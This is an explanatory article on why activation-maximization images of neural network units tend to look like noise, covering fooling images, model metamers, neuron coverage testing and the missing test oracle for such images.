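# Why activation-maximization images look like noise, and why testers cannot mark them pass or fail

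## Activation maximization and the parts of a test case

Activation maximization is a technique for examining a trained neural network by searching for an input, usually an image, that makes one chosen part of the network respond as strongly as possible. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced it in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009) as a way to see what a part deep inside a network had learned to detect, and researchers still use it for that purpose. *SALVE* (2025) applies it to features that an auxiliary network finds in an image classifier, and *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies it to the internal units of vision models.

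Software testers look for inputs that exercise the parts of a program that ordinary inputs leave idle, and activation maximization finds such inputs for a neural network. But unless the search is constrained to stay near real images, it usually produces static or fine repetitive patterns that people cannot recognize. A tester can run the network on such an image but has no correct answer to compare with the output.

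### Classifiers, units and gradients

An image classifier is a function that takes an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. The image is an array of numbers, each giving the brightness of one colour at one pixel. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) uses CaffeNet for most of its examples. CaffeNet takes an image of 227 by 227 pixels in three colours, or 154,587 numbers. It outputs 1,000 probabilities, one for each category in a standard benchmark drawn from ImageNet, a large collection of hand-labelled photographs.

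The network has layers of neurons between its input and its output. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its own weights, adds them up with a constant called the bias, and usually passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation for the input image. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, so the activation depends only on the image x and can be written a(x). A "unit" here means whatever part of the network a(x) measures, which can be one neuron, a group of neurons that share the same weights, or the score for one class.

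The gradient of a(x) with respect to the input, ∂a/∂x, is an array of the same size as the image. Each entry gives the rate at which the activation changes when one pixel value changes and the others are held fixed. If a pixel's entry is 0.5, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the activation by about 0.005. Software computes all the entries in one backward pass, applying the chain rule layer by layer from the unit down to the pixels. Training uses almost the same computation, but takes the gradient with respect to the weights while holding the image fixed.

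### The search

In its plainest form the objective is

x* = argmax a(x),

the image x* at which the unit's activation is highest. The usual way to look for it is gradient ascent: begin somewhere and move the image repeatedly a small distance in the direction of the gradient. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, write the step as

x ← x + η ∂a/∂x,

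where η, the step size, is a small number that the researcher picks by trial. For a small enough η, one step raises the activation by roughly η times the sum of the squared entries of the gradient. Nothing guarantees that the climb ends at the highest point there is, since a(x) can have many separate peaks.

Erhan and colleagues described the same step in words, but they searched only among inputs of a fixed size, ‖x‖ = ρ, where ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. The plain form lacks this condition. For a first-layer neuron, the activation before any nonlinear function is w·x + b, with weights w and bias b, so the gradient is w for every image. Without the condition, each step adds another ηw to the image, and the activation grows for as long as the search runs. With the size fixed at ρ, the solution is the image proportional to w, which is a picture of the neuron's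 weights. No such formula exists for deeper layers, so the image has to be found by searching.

Erhan and colleagues trained on images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. The search started from static, with 784 pixel values drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. At each step, it computed the gradient of one neuron's activation, adjusted the pixels along that gradient, and rescaled the image to the average norm of the images in the dataset. It stopped when the activation had almost stopped rising. They ran the search from nine random starts for each neuron and kept the image with the highest activation.

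Most of the nine starting points led to roughly the same pattern, which surprised Erhan and colleagues, and some patterns in the third layer looked like pseudo-digits. The first published results of the method were therefore fairly legible, but the networks and images were small. On patches of natural photographs that were 20 by 20 pixels instead of 12 by 12, the search no longer settled on a single pattern. The researchers suspected that the earlier searches had succeeded because the data were simple.

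They also let pixel values leave the 0-to-1 range of the digit images, because keeping the search within it gave worse results. They wanted a picture of what the neuron responds to, so x* did not have to be a possible member of the dataset. Whether x* could belong to the dataset matters much more to a tester.

Nguyen and colleagues show an unconstrained search, one that maximizes a unit's response with no condition on the image, run on a modern classifier, CaffeNet. The search starts from a random image and follows the gradient of CaffeNet's "bell pepper" output. The final image drives that output high, and CaffeNet classifies it as a bell pepper, but a person sees only high-frequency noise, with brightness and colour that jump from one pixel to the next.

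The stopping point is a choice. Zhu and Cangelosi always run 1,000 steps. Nguyen and colleagues mention stopping once the activation passes a chosen threshold, which suits testers best.

An alternative to synthesizing an image is to run a large dataset through the network and keep the photographs that activate the unit most. Nguyen and colleagues object that the dataset may contain no image that shows what the unit responds to, and that a photograph of a bird on a branch doesn't show whether the unit responded to the bird or the branch. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* adds that evaluating every unit on a great many images takes a lot of computation. Photographs from a labelled dataset do have an advantage for testing that these comparisons leave out, because somebody has already written down what they show.

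### What the search can target

*Feature Visualization* (2017) lists the possible targets by their place in the network. The smallest is a single hidden neuron, which lies between the input and output. In a convolutional network, the standard design for images at the time, a neuron is identified by its layer, horizontal and vertical position, and channel number. Neurons in the same layer and channel apply the same weights at different places in the image. One might respond to a curved edge in the top left corner, while its neighbour responds to the same edge slightly further right.

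A channel is the whole set of such neurons, and a search that targets it rewards the pattern wherever it appears. Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* come from channels. Vision transformers, a newer design, cut the image into patches and process them as a sequence. They have no convolutional channels, so Zhu and Cangelosi use one coordinate of the internal representation across all the patches as the nearest equivalent.

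The last kind of target is a class output, for which the researcher must choose between maximizing a logit and maximizing a probability. A logit is the network's raw score for a class. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. Maximizing the probability can fail to strengthen the evidence for the target class, because the probability also rises when other logits fall. With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, the first class has a probability of 0.88. If the second logit falls to −3, that probability rises to 0.99, although the first logit is still 2. Zhu and Cangelosi therefore maximize the logit, and *Feature Visualization* also reports better-looking images from logits.

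A high logit for a class doesn't guarantee that the network predicts that class. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image that maximizes the logit for "hartebeest" is likely to raise the logit for "impala" too, because the two antelopes look alike, and the impala logit can end up higher.

Of the three targets, only a class output has a name, which a tester may mistake for the correct answer for the image. A hidden neuron or channel is identified only by its position in the network. The patterns that Erhan and colleagues published are all for hidden units. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) credits later work with extending the method to images of whole classes.

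### What a test case needs

A test of a classifier consists of an input, an expected label, and a comparison of that label with the network's output. For example, a tester who shows the network a photograph of a car already knows that the answer should be "car" and checks whether the network gives it. Without an expected label, the tester cannot mark the output pass or fail.

Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, put this formally. Let X be the set of possible inputs and Y the set of labels. A test oracle is a function O from X to Y that assigns to each input x its correct label O(x). The network returns a confidence f_y(x) for every label y, and its prediction f_pred(x) is the label with the highest confidence. A test case with input x then fails if

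f_pred(x) ≠ O(x).

This definition uses confidence only to select the prediction. An output of 99.9% for "car" fails if O(x) is "truck", and an output of 30% for "car" passes if O(x) is "car" and every other class scores lower.

Software testers used the term "oracle" long before neural networks came into wide use. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define a test oracle as a function that accepts or rejects a system's behaviour, whereas the oracle of Dunn and colleagues gives the correct label. This difference is small for a classifier, because anyone who has the correct label can accept or reject the classifier's output by comparing the two. A more important difference is that the oracle of Barr and colleagues is a partial function, so it may return no verdict for some behaviours. They reserve the total version, which always gives the right answer, for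 an idealized "ground truth" that testers can know only in trivial cases. Dunn and colleagues let X contain every array of pixel values and define O on all of it, so under their notation a square of static has a correct label, just as a photograph does. Their method does not need this assumption, because they generate images that are meant to show a known class.

In practice, testers have no direct access to O. If they did, as Dunn and colleagues remark, nobody would need to train a network to approximate it. Asking a person to label each new input costs too much at scale. Testers usually set aside part of a labelled dataset before training and test on that, which limits them to images that somebody has already collected and labelled. Dunn and colleagues conclude that a practical method of generating tests has to produce x and O(x) together.

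### Why testers look for inactive units

Labelled photographs may also leave much of a network inactive, just as tests of conventional software may leave some of its code unrun. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a program whose bug appears only when the input equals one particular number, which random testing will almost never produce. Programmers guard against this by measuring code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests run. Code coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested, because the network's code mostly repeats the same arithmetic for every image. In most of the systems that Pei and colleagues tried, a single random input ran all of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons.

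They proposed to count neurons instead. Let N be the set of neurons in the network, T the set of test inputs, out(n, x) the output of neuron n for input x, and t a threshold that the tester chooses, for instance 0. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test input pushes above the threshold:

NCov(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x ∈ T}| / |N|.

The formula in *DeepXplore* has "for all x", but the definition in words and the algorithm both require "at least one". In the paper's example, a toy network has eight neurons and a picture of a red car activates five of them, so the coverage is 5/8, or 0.625. A second picture that activated two of the remaining three would raise it to 7/8, whether or not it also activated any of the first five.

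Testers want high neuron coverage for the same reason they want high code coverage. A fault that shows only when a certain neuron is active will escape every test that leaves the neuron inactive. Pei and colleagues imagine a network that sorts pictures into faces and cars and mistakes a clown's red nose for part of a car. Tests without a clown would miss this error, even though a red car and an ordinary face would be enough to count both the "red" neuron and the "nose" neuron as covered. Researchers still dispute whether higher coverage exposes more errors. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, lists this question among the open challenges.

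A tester who accepts the aim can use activation maximization with a hidden neuron as the target. *DeepXplore* describes a testing program of the same name that records which neurons the tests have activated, picks one that is still inactive, and changes the input by gradient ascent to push that neuron's output above t. The program starts from real images, permits only certain changes, such as different lighting, and at the same time rewards disagreement between several networks. Its inputs reached 34.4% higher neuron coverage on average than the same number of randomly picked inputs.

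The coverage formula includes neither those restrictions nor O. An image of static that lifts an inactive neuron above the threshold adds as much to NCov(T) as a photograph that does the same, and the tester can compute the gain without knowing what either image shows. Barr and colleagues described the same gap in conventional software, where nearly four decades of research on generating inputs automatically had left the checking of outputs unsolved. Activation maximization produces x*, and running the network on it produces f_pred(x*), but neither step produces O(x*).

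## Images that satisfy a network and mean nothing to people

The noise-like images from an unconstrained search show two kinds of high-frequency pattern. In static, each pixel's value is unrelated to the values around it. In a fine repetitive pattern, such as a checkerboard with squares one pixel wide, neighbouring pixels also differ sharply, but in a regular way. Some searches instead return clean stripes, grids or symmetrical shapes, which do not look like noise but still contain no object that people can recognise.

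Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune showed in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) that a network can assign both noisy and regular images of this sort to familiar classes with near certainty. They called these fooling images. They had hoped instead that their searches would produce pictures people could recognize.

### Evolving an image without a gradient

The experiments used two classifiers. LeNet was trained on MNIST, a standard collection with 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and had an error rate of 0.94%. AlexNet, a close relative of CaffeNet, was trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, and its top prediction was wrong 42.6% of the time.

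Nguyen and colleagues made most of their images by evolutionary search. Their algorithm keeps the best image found so far for every class. In each round it picks one of these images, changes it at random and runs the network on the result. If the new image gets a higher confidence score for some class than that class's current best, it replaces that image. The algorithm needs only the network's outputs, so it can also be used to test whether unrecognizable images appear when the search doesn't use gradients.

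The outcome depends on how the algorithm stores an image. The direct encoding stores every pixel value separately, which takes 784 numbers for a digit and 196,608 for an ImageNet picture. Each number starts at a random value and at first has a 10% chance of changing in each generation. That chance halves every 1,000 generations. The images therefore start as static, and they mostly stay that way because nothing links a pixel to its neighbours.

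The second encoding stores a small network called a compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN, which takes a pixel's coordinates (x, y) and returns the pixel's colour. Running the CPPN at every position draws the whole picture. Evolution alters the CPPN's connections, weights and functions. If x passes through a bell-shaped Gaussian function, which has the same value at −x and x, the picture is symmetrical from left to right. If y passes through a sine function, the picture repeats from top to bottom. One change to the CPPN can alter thousands of pixels together, which is why its images are regular.

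CPPNs can draw recognizable things. Visitors to the website Picbreeder evolve CPPN images by choosing the ones they like, and have produced pictures they could name. When Nguyen and colleagues ran AlexNet on some of these, its top prediction was often related to the name the breeder had chosen. The second encoding could therefore have produced recognizable images if the search had favoured them.

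### How confident the networks were

The table gives the median confidence that each search reached.

| Network | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | Direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (digits) | CPPN | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | CPPN | 5,000 | 88.11% |

Within 50 generations, every run of the direct encoding had produced, for each of the ten digits, an image of static that LeNet classified as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that LeNet was easy to fool because its training set was small, so they tested AlexNet, which was trained on a larger one.

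With the direct encoding, whose images look like static, the search failed to reach high confidence for many ImageNet classes even after 20,000 generations, though it reached 99% or more for 45 of the 1,000. The CPPN encoding, which produces regular designs, did far better in 5,000 generations, and many of its images scored 99.99% or more. Some are attractive enough that a juried student art exhibition at the University of Wyoming accepted a selection of them.

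AlexNet's median confidence across the 50,000 photographs of the ImageNet validation set was 60.3%, compared with 88.11% for the CPPN images. The median was 86.7% for the photographs that AlexNet classified correctly and 33.7% for the rest. A tester who saw only the confidence could not have told a typical CPPN image from a typical photograph that AlexNet classified correctly.

The CPPN search did worst on dogs and cats, which make up a large share of the ImageNet classes. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may have learned these classes better because it was trained on more images of dogs and cats than of anything else. They also suggest that the search may have struggled to raise the network's confidence in one breed without also raising it for similar breeds, which matters because the softmax function makes the confidences for all classes add up to 100%. The experiments do not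 distinguish between these explanations.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried activation maximization, following the gradient of a class's probability. They started from the average ImageNet image with a little random noise added, and stopped when AlexNet's confidence reached 99.99%. The results were again mostly unrecognizable, but they looked different from both sets of evolved images. Evolutionary search had also produced fooling images, so gradients cannot fully explain them, though they may explain why a gradient search favours the patterns it does.

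The researchers themselves judged that people would not recognize these images, and the paper reports no recognition test with other viewers. They also describe exceptions among the CPPN images, including a bagel, a computer keyboard and a chain-link fence, where a viewer who is told the class can see the likeness.

### Features that are enough for a class

Many of the CPPN images contain features of their class. The "starfish" combines a watery blue with orange, the "baseball" has red stitches on white, and the "remote control" is a grid of buttons. Among the digits, images that LeNet classified as 1 tend to have vertical bars, and those it classified as 2 tend to have a horizontal bar in the lower half.

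Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the search needs to produce only features that distinguish a class from the others on the list. If red stitching on white occurs only in baseballs among the things AlexNet has learned, the stitching can raise its confidence in "baseball" even when the image contains no ball. People also expect to see the object's other parts, arranged correctly.

Two further observations fit this reading. Many CPPN images repeat one element many times, and when the researchers removed some of the copies by hand, confidence often fell slightly. The extra copies had therefore added to the network's confidence, even though a real remote control, for example, has a limited number of buttons. Within a single run, related classes, such as three kinds of lizard, also tended to get similar images, while separate runs found different images for the same classes. Apparently, several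 different sets of features can produce high confidence in the same class.

In 2014 Nguyen and colleagues suggested that networks tend to learn such parts rather than the overall structure of objects, but they later withdrew from that position. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) started their searches from averages of similar training photographs and added penalties for unnatural images. The resulting pictures had coherent objects and fitting backgrounds, which suggested that the network had learned global structure. The two results are compatible, because a network may respond to a whole baseball and still give a high score to stitching alone. Nothing in an unconstrained search requires the rest of the ball to appear.

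### Whether one network's fooling images fool another

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether fooling images exploit only accidents in one network's weights. They trained pairs of networks with the same design and data but different random starting weights, then evolved CPPN images on one network in each pair and ran the other on them. If the images exploited only such accidents, the second network should not classify them the same way.

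For ImageNet, the second network assigned the same class as the first to 64.4% of the images, averaged over both directions. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would give about 0.1% agreement. For digits, agreement was 46.0%, against 10% by guessing. Both networks assigned the same class with at least 99% confidence to fewer images, 6.1% for ImageNet and 27.3% for digits. When the two networks agreed on an ImageNet class, the first was more confident in 96.6% of cases.

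Networks with different designs agreed even less often. *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* reports that AlexNet chose the same class for 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet, a deeper and more accurate network. GoogLeNet chose the same class for 17.3% of the images evolved on AlexNet. Most images therefore failed to transfer, but far more did than chance would explain. Networks trained on the same photographs share some of the features, but others are specific to one network.

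The researchers also evolved images against several networks together. When they scored each image by the average confidence of CaffeNet, AlexNet and GoogLeNet, the score reached 90% or more for 231 of the 1,000 classes within 4,000 generations.

AlexNet and LeNet are old, but newer networks still have the same weakness. *SPOOF* (2025) repeated both kinds of evolutionary search on modern convolutional networks and vision transformers, and again found unrecognizable images that the networks classified with high confidence. ViT-B/16, a transformer, was the easiest to fool, reaching near-certain misclassifications after far fewer queries than the convolutional networks needed.

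### Other odd images, and what people see in them

A fooling image is easy to confuse with an adversarial example, the better-known way of making a classifier fail. To make an adversarial example, an attacker alters a correctly classified photograph too slightly for people to notice. The network's prediction changes, for instance from "lion" to "library", but people still see the lion. *Intriguing Differences Between Zero-Shot and Systematic Evaluations of Vision-Language Transformer Models* (2024) describes a more recent case.

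The pictures in that 2024 paper still look like parachutes, but the vision-language model ImageBind classifies them with high confidence as a tench, a spaniel or a church. Adding a little random noise doesn't change these predictions, but adding slightly more returns most of them to "parachute".

A tester knows the expected label for an adversarial example because the photograph it was made from, its seed, already had a label, and the change was too small to make that label wrong. A fooling image that began as static has no labeled seed to supply an expected label.

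Starting from a seed does not guarantee a recognizable image if the search moves too far from it. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes the reverse of the usual attack: the search degrades images heavily while the network's accuracy stays at 100%. The study used CLIP, a separate and more broadly trained model, as a stand-in for human viewers. At the largest changes, CLIP's accuracy fell to 24% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and to 33% on ImageNet, where guessing would give 10%. Random noise of the same strength left CLIP at 61% on ImageNet. Because CLIP is only a proxy, these figures do not measure how many people would have recognized the images.

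An ambiguous image has more than one defensible label. Nguyen and colleagues (2016) cite ImageNet photographs labelled "grocery store" that show rows of apples and arguably belong under "apple". A tester could accept either label in such a case. People can see what the photograph shows and disagree only about which label fits best.

Images such as line drawings, silhouettes and the named pictures on Picbreeder can also look nothing like photographs and still be easy to recognize. In *Seeing Through the Mask*, Jabary, Kuzhagaliyev and colleagues (2024) laid conspicuous masks over the pictures used in CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs. People could still solve the puzzles, but the accuracy of every model they tried fell by more than 50 percentage points. The masked pictures don't look like photographs, but they still have a correct answer. A fooling image lacks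 a recognizable subject, and making it look more like a photograph would not necessarily supply one.

### Model metamers and a test with human viewers

Model metamers are the images most closely related to fooling images. In perception research, metamers are physically different stimuli that an observer cannot tell apart. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activations as a given photograph at some stage of a network, although its pixels may be quite different.

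Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made them by a search much like activation maximization. They recorded the activations A that a photograph produces at the chosen stage. They then started from white noise and changed the pixels over 24,000 steps, with the network's weights fixed, to reduce

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖,

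where A′ stands for the activations that the changing image produces. Instead of driving one unit as high as possible, this search brings all the units of a stage to the values that a real photograph gives them. Everything after that stage depends only on those values, so the network also ends with the same classification.

Feather and colleagues then measured how well people recognize such images, which Nguyen and colleagues had judged by eye. They took 400 ImageNet photographs from 16 everyday categories, such as bear, chair and truck, and made metamers of them at several stages of ten networks. Participants saw an image for 0.3 seconds and clicked on one of 16 icons, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. In an earlier laboratory version of the task, people had correctly classified about 89% of ordinary photographs.

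Metamers from the early stages looked much like the original photographs. Participants' recognition declined from stage to stage and was close to chance at the latest stages, while the networks recognized the metamers as well as they recognized the photographs. Many late-stage metamers looked like noise. Participants' mistakes showed no reliable pattern, so they were not consistently mistaking the images for some other category.

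Feather and colleagues found much the same in four networks trained without class labels, so training on labels cannot be the only cause. Metamers were easier to recognize when they came from networks with adversarial training, which learn from adversarial examples paired with the correct labels. Even so, people recognized late-stage metamers less well than natural images in every model tested.

A late-stage metamer keeps the network's prediction but no longer looks like anything to people, the opposite of an adversarial example, which changes the prediction while looking the same to people as its seed. Participants who saw only the metamer could not identify the label of the photograph it was made from, which is a reason not to reuse that label in testing.

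An image can be unrecognizable without pushing a unit far beyond its normal activity. A metamer's activations match those of an ordinary photograph, yet it can still look like noise. In fooling images, the extreme responses produced by the search may still contribute to making the image unrecognizable.

Other networks generally failed to recognize late-stage metamers of ResNet50, a standard convolutional network. Across all models and stages, the metamers that other networks recognized were largely the ones people also recognized. Feather and colleagues infer that much of what makes metamers unrecognizable is specific to the network that produced them. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* had found more agreement between networks, but its images contained features of a class. The metamer search does not directly optimize for such features.

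Later work has repeated the finding. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) added a vision transformer to the models and confirmed that late-stage metamers of single networks remain unrecognizable. Metamers that matched several networks at once were easier to recognize. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) reports a sharp decline in other networks' ability to interpret late-stage metamers of standard networks.

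### Searches inside an image generator

An unconstrained search also ends in noise in networks other than classifiers. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, applied activation maximization to Stable Diffusion 1.5, a diffusion model that generates pictures. The model starts with random noise in a compressed array called a latent and removes the noise over many steps. A decoder then turns the latent into pixels. The search changes the latent instead of the pixels.

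The researchers targeted raw channels in one layer and features that a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network, had extracted from the same layer's activity. Such features tend to respond to a single concept, whereas a raw channel may respond to several unrelated ones. For six channels and six features, the researchers compared a search that started from random noise with one that started from a prior image, which the model generated while they artificially strengthened the target.

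When the searches started from random noise, all six for raw channels ended in dense fragments with no recognizable content, and all six for autoencoder features ended in images that the researchers could not tell from noise. Using the prior image gave a better result for all twelve targets. Among the raw channels, one search now produced trees and hills, another feathers and bird-like structures, and a third flowers. Some of the other results, such as soft reddish tones or diagonal green strokes, were coherent but showed nothing a person could name.

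The evidence comes from only one layer of one model, and Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged the images by eye because no accepted measure of interpretability exists. They also compared the starting points before tuning the other constraints on the search, so a random start might do better with those constraints in place. The prior image did not always prevent noise. For one raw channel, the final method produced butterfly-like shapes at one step of the denoising process and noise at two others.

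In the early layers of the same model, a simpler search without the full set of constraints produced clear images of geometric and coloured patterns. Szokalski and Modrzejewski attribute the difference to depth, because the gradient for an early unit passes through fewer convolutional layers before reaching the input.

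## Why the search ends in high-frequency patterns

Even a classifier with one linear unit and two input pixels can respond most strongly to an input that doesn't look like its class, so misleading images don't require depth. Still, Szokalski and Modrzejewski got clear images from early layers, which suggests that depth makes the noise worse.

Researchers have proposed three causes, which can act together: neighbouring pixels are correlated, convolutional networks sample pixels unevenly, and the search can reach images unlike those in training, for which the network's responses were not constrained. The best evidence comes from comparing networks with the same design but different training.

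### A classifier with two pixels

Suppose an image has only two pixels, side by side, and each value gives the pixel's brightness relative to the average. Images of class A vary around d = (1, 0.8) and images of class B around −d, so both pixels are brighter on average in class A. Within each class, each pixel has a variance of 1 and the two have a covariance of 0.9, so they tend to get brighter and darker together, as neighbouring pixels do when the lighting changes. Let Σ be the covariance matrix, with 1 on its diagonal and 0.9 off it.

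Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, analyse this kind of problem for any number of pixels. When the variation within each class is Gaussian, the most accurate classifier computes w·x, where

w = Σ⁻¹d,

and chooses class A if the result is positive. Here w ≈ (1.47, −0.53). The second weight is negative even though class A brightens the second pixel.

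The negative weight helps because the second pixel carries information about the lighting. Strong light can brighten the first pixel of a class B image enough to suggest class A. It usually brightens the second pixel too, so subtracting part of the second pixel's value cancels much of the error. The first pixel alone classifies 84.1% of images correctly, and the weights w raise this to 84.8%. Using d as the weights gives only 82.5%, because the lighting then affects the score through both pixels.

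When the image's length is fixed, as in Erhan and colleagues' search, the best input is proportional to w. At length 1 it is (0.94, −0.34), a bright pixel beside a dark one, and it scores 1.56. The class pattern d, scaled to the same length, is (0.78, 0.62) and scores 0.82. The unit responds almost twice as strongly to a contrast that the average image of class A doesn't have as it does to the class pattern.

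Any two-pixel image is the sum of a common part, equal in both pixels, and a contrast part, equal and opposite. In this example, the common part has a variance of 1.9 and the contrast part 0.1. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ divides each part by its variance, which makes the contrast part 19 times stronger relative to the common part. Contrast makes up about 1% of the squared length of d and 82% of the squared length of w.

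The contrast appears only if the classes differ at least slightly in the direction in which images vary little. If class A brightened both pixels equally, so that d = (1, 1), the two weights would be equal and the best input would be uniformly bright.

The result also depends on how the search measures the size of an image. Suppose each of the two pixels may independently take any value from −1 to 1. The best input is then (1, −1), the strongest contrast available. If the search instead fixes xᵀΣ⁻¹x, which makes unusual changes count as large, the best input is proportional to Σw = d, the class pattern. *Feature Visualization* reports the corresponding effect in a deep network. Steepest ascent under a limit on each pixel increased high frequencies, while steepest ascent in a space without the correlations between pixels reduced them. The noise therefore comes partly from the unit and partly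 from a measure of size that ignores how unusual a change is.

### Filters and patterns

Researchers who analyse brain recordings met this problem earlier. They call w a filter, because it extracts a signal from the data, and d a pattern, because it describes how the signal appears in the data. Haufe and colleagues warned in 2014 that a filter need not resemble its pattern, and showed how to convert one into the other. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* gives their formula as

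a = Σ_X w,

where Σ_X is the covariance matrix of the inputs and a is the pattern. In the two-pixel example, multiplying w by Σ gives back (1, 0.8). Using the covariance of both classes together makes the result longer but leaves its direction the same.

*Envelope reconstruction of speech and music highlights stronger tracking of speech* makes the same correction before interpreting a model that reconstructs sound from the brain's electrical activity. Without the correction, large weights could come from cancelling irrelevant correlations rather than from a response to the sound.

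*Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) applies the distinction to image networks. It starts with a linear model whose input is the sum of a signal and a distractor, which is variation irrelevant to the output, such as the lighting in the two-pixel example. The weights have to cancel the distractor, so their direction depends on both. Activation maximization on a linear unit returns the filter, but a person who wants to see what the unit detects expects the pattern.

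A deep network has no single weight vector, but its gradient acts as one near any given image. *Learning how to explain neural networks* argues that nonlinear models have the same problem as linear ones. The difference between filter and pattern is a mathematical fact for linear units, but it is still a conjecture that the same cancelling produces most of the noise in a deep network's image.

### Faint detail that helps classification

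The two-pixel calculation extends to whole photographs described as sums of low- and high-frequency waves. In natural images, the power of these waves falls roughly as 1/f², where f is the frequency, so fine detail is weak. When the correlation between two pixels depends only on their relative position, the waves vary independently, and Σ⁻¹ divides each wave by its power.

The ideal linear classifier therefore multiplies each wave in the class difference by f², where f is the wave's frequency. Even if the amplitude of the class difference falls in proportion to 1/f, the amplitude of the weights grows in proportion to f, so the best input looks much finer and harsher than the class difference. This calculation assumes Gaussian classes with the same covariance, and a network trained on real photographs may not come close to the ideal.

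Many faint cues can also add up to a strong one. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a classification problem with one cue that is usually right and many that are barely better than guessing. With 10,000 faint cues, each shifted by 0.03 towards the correct class and varying with a standard deviation of 1, any one cue is right about 51% of the time, but their average is right 99.9% of the time. Moving every cue by 0.06 towards the wrong class reverses the answer, even though 0.06 is tiny compared with each cue's ordinary variation. The paper reports something similar in a linear classifier of handwritten digits, which gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label.

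Ilyas and colleagues tested whether deep networks use cues that people can't see. For each training photograph, they chose a target class at random and altered the photograph very slightly until an ordinary network classified it as that class. They then labelled the altered photograph with the target class, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". Finally, they trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

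The new network classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original data gave 95.3%. On a reduced version of ImageNet with a few broad classes, it reached 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for training on the original data. The slight alterations must have contained information that also helps classify real photographs.

The search for the alterations might have added faint traces of the target class's visible features. Ilyas and colleagues addressed this with a second version, in which the original class determined the target, so that every dog, for instance, was labeled "cat". A network that relied on what people see would then consistently learn the wrong answer. Accuracy fell to 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet, but stayed well above chance.

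These experiments show that ordinary networks learn cues that help with classification but that people cannot see. Ilyas and colleagues did not measure the frequency of these cues, so the link to high-frequency patterns remains indirect. They also acknowledge that some adversarial examples exploit no useful cues. Even so, an unrecognizable image can contain patterns that help the network classify real photographs.

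### Checkerboards in the gradient

The design of a convolutional network can add its own regular pattern. A convolutional layer slides a small filter across the image, and a strided layer moves it by more than one pixel at a time to produce a smaller output. In a single row of pixels, a filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. It therefore covers pixel 3 twice but pixel 4 only once.

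The backward pass adds up the contributions from every filter position that covers a pixel. If each contribution is 1, the gradient along the row alternates between 2 and 1 away from the ends. In two dimensions, it takes the values 4, 2 and 1 in a repeating grid. A search that adds this gradient to the image at every step produces the same grid in the image. A filter four pixels wide would cover every pixel twice, but its weights could still differ between odd and even positions, so equal coverage doesn't guarantee a uniform gradient.

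Pooling has a similar effect. Max pooling, a common form, keeps only the largest value in each small block, such as a two-by-two block. During backpropagation, the block's whole gradient goes to the position that held the largest value, and the other three positions get none. Deeper layers have coarser grids, so several strided or pooling layers can produce overlapping patterns of different sizes.

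*Feature Visualization* shows checkerboard patterns in the size of the gradient after each strided convolution or pooling layer, and cites *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016). It says these layers appear to be an important part of the explanation for the high-frequency patterns, but that researchers don't fully understand why the patterns form. How much the checkerboards contribute to the final image is uncertain because *Feature Visualization* doesn't measure it.

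This uneven coverage can't be the only cause. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, ran searches on a version of CLIP whose image network is a vision transformer. Its 32-by-32-pixel patches don't overlap, so uneven coverage cannot arise. Yet all the images the paper displays from these searches look like noise.

### Directions that training left free

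The faint cues in Ilyas and colleagues' experiments affect the network because they help it classify images. Other directions in image space may affect it only because training did nothing to prevent it.

Suppose that in a set of handwritten digits, one corner pixel is black, with the value 0, in every training image. A linear unit multiplies that pixel by a weight, and the product is always 0, so training does not change the weight unless some other rule shrinks it. The weight otherwise keeps its random starting value. Activation maximization then brightens the pixel if the weight is positive and darkens it if the weight is negative. With many such pixels, the result is static that carries no information about any class.

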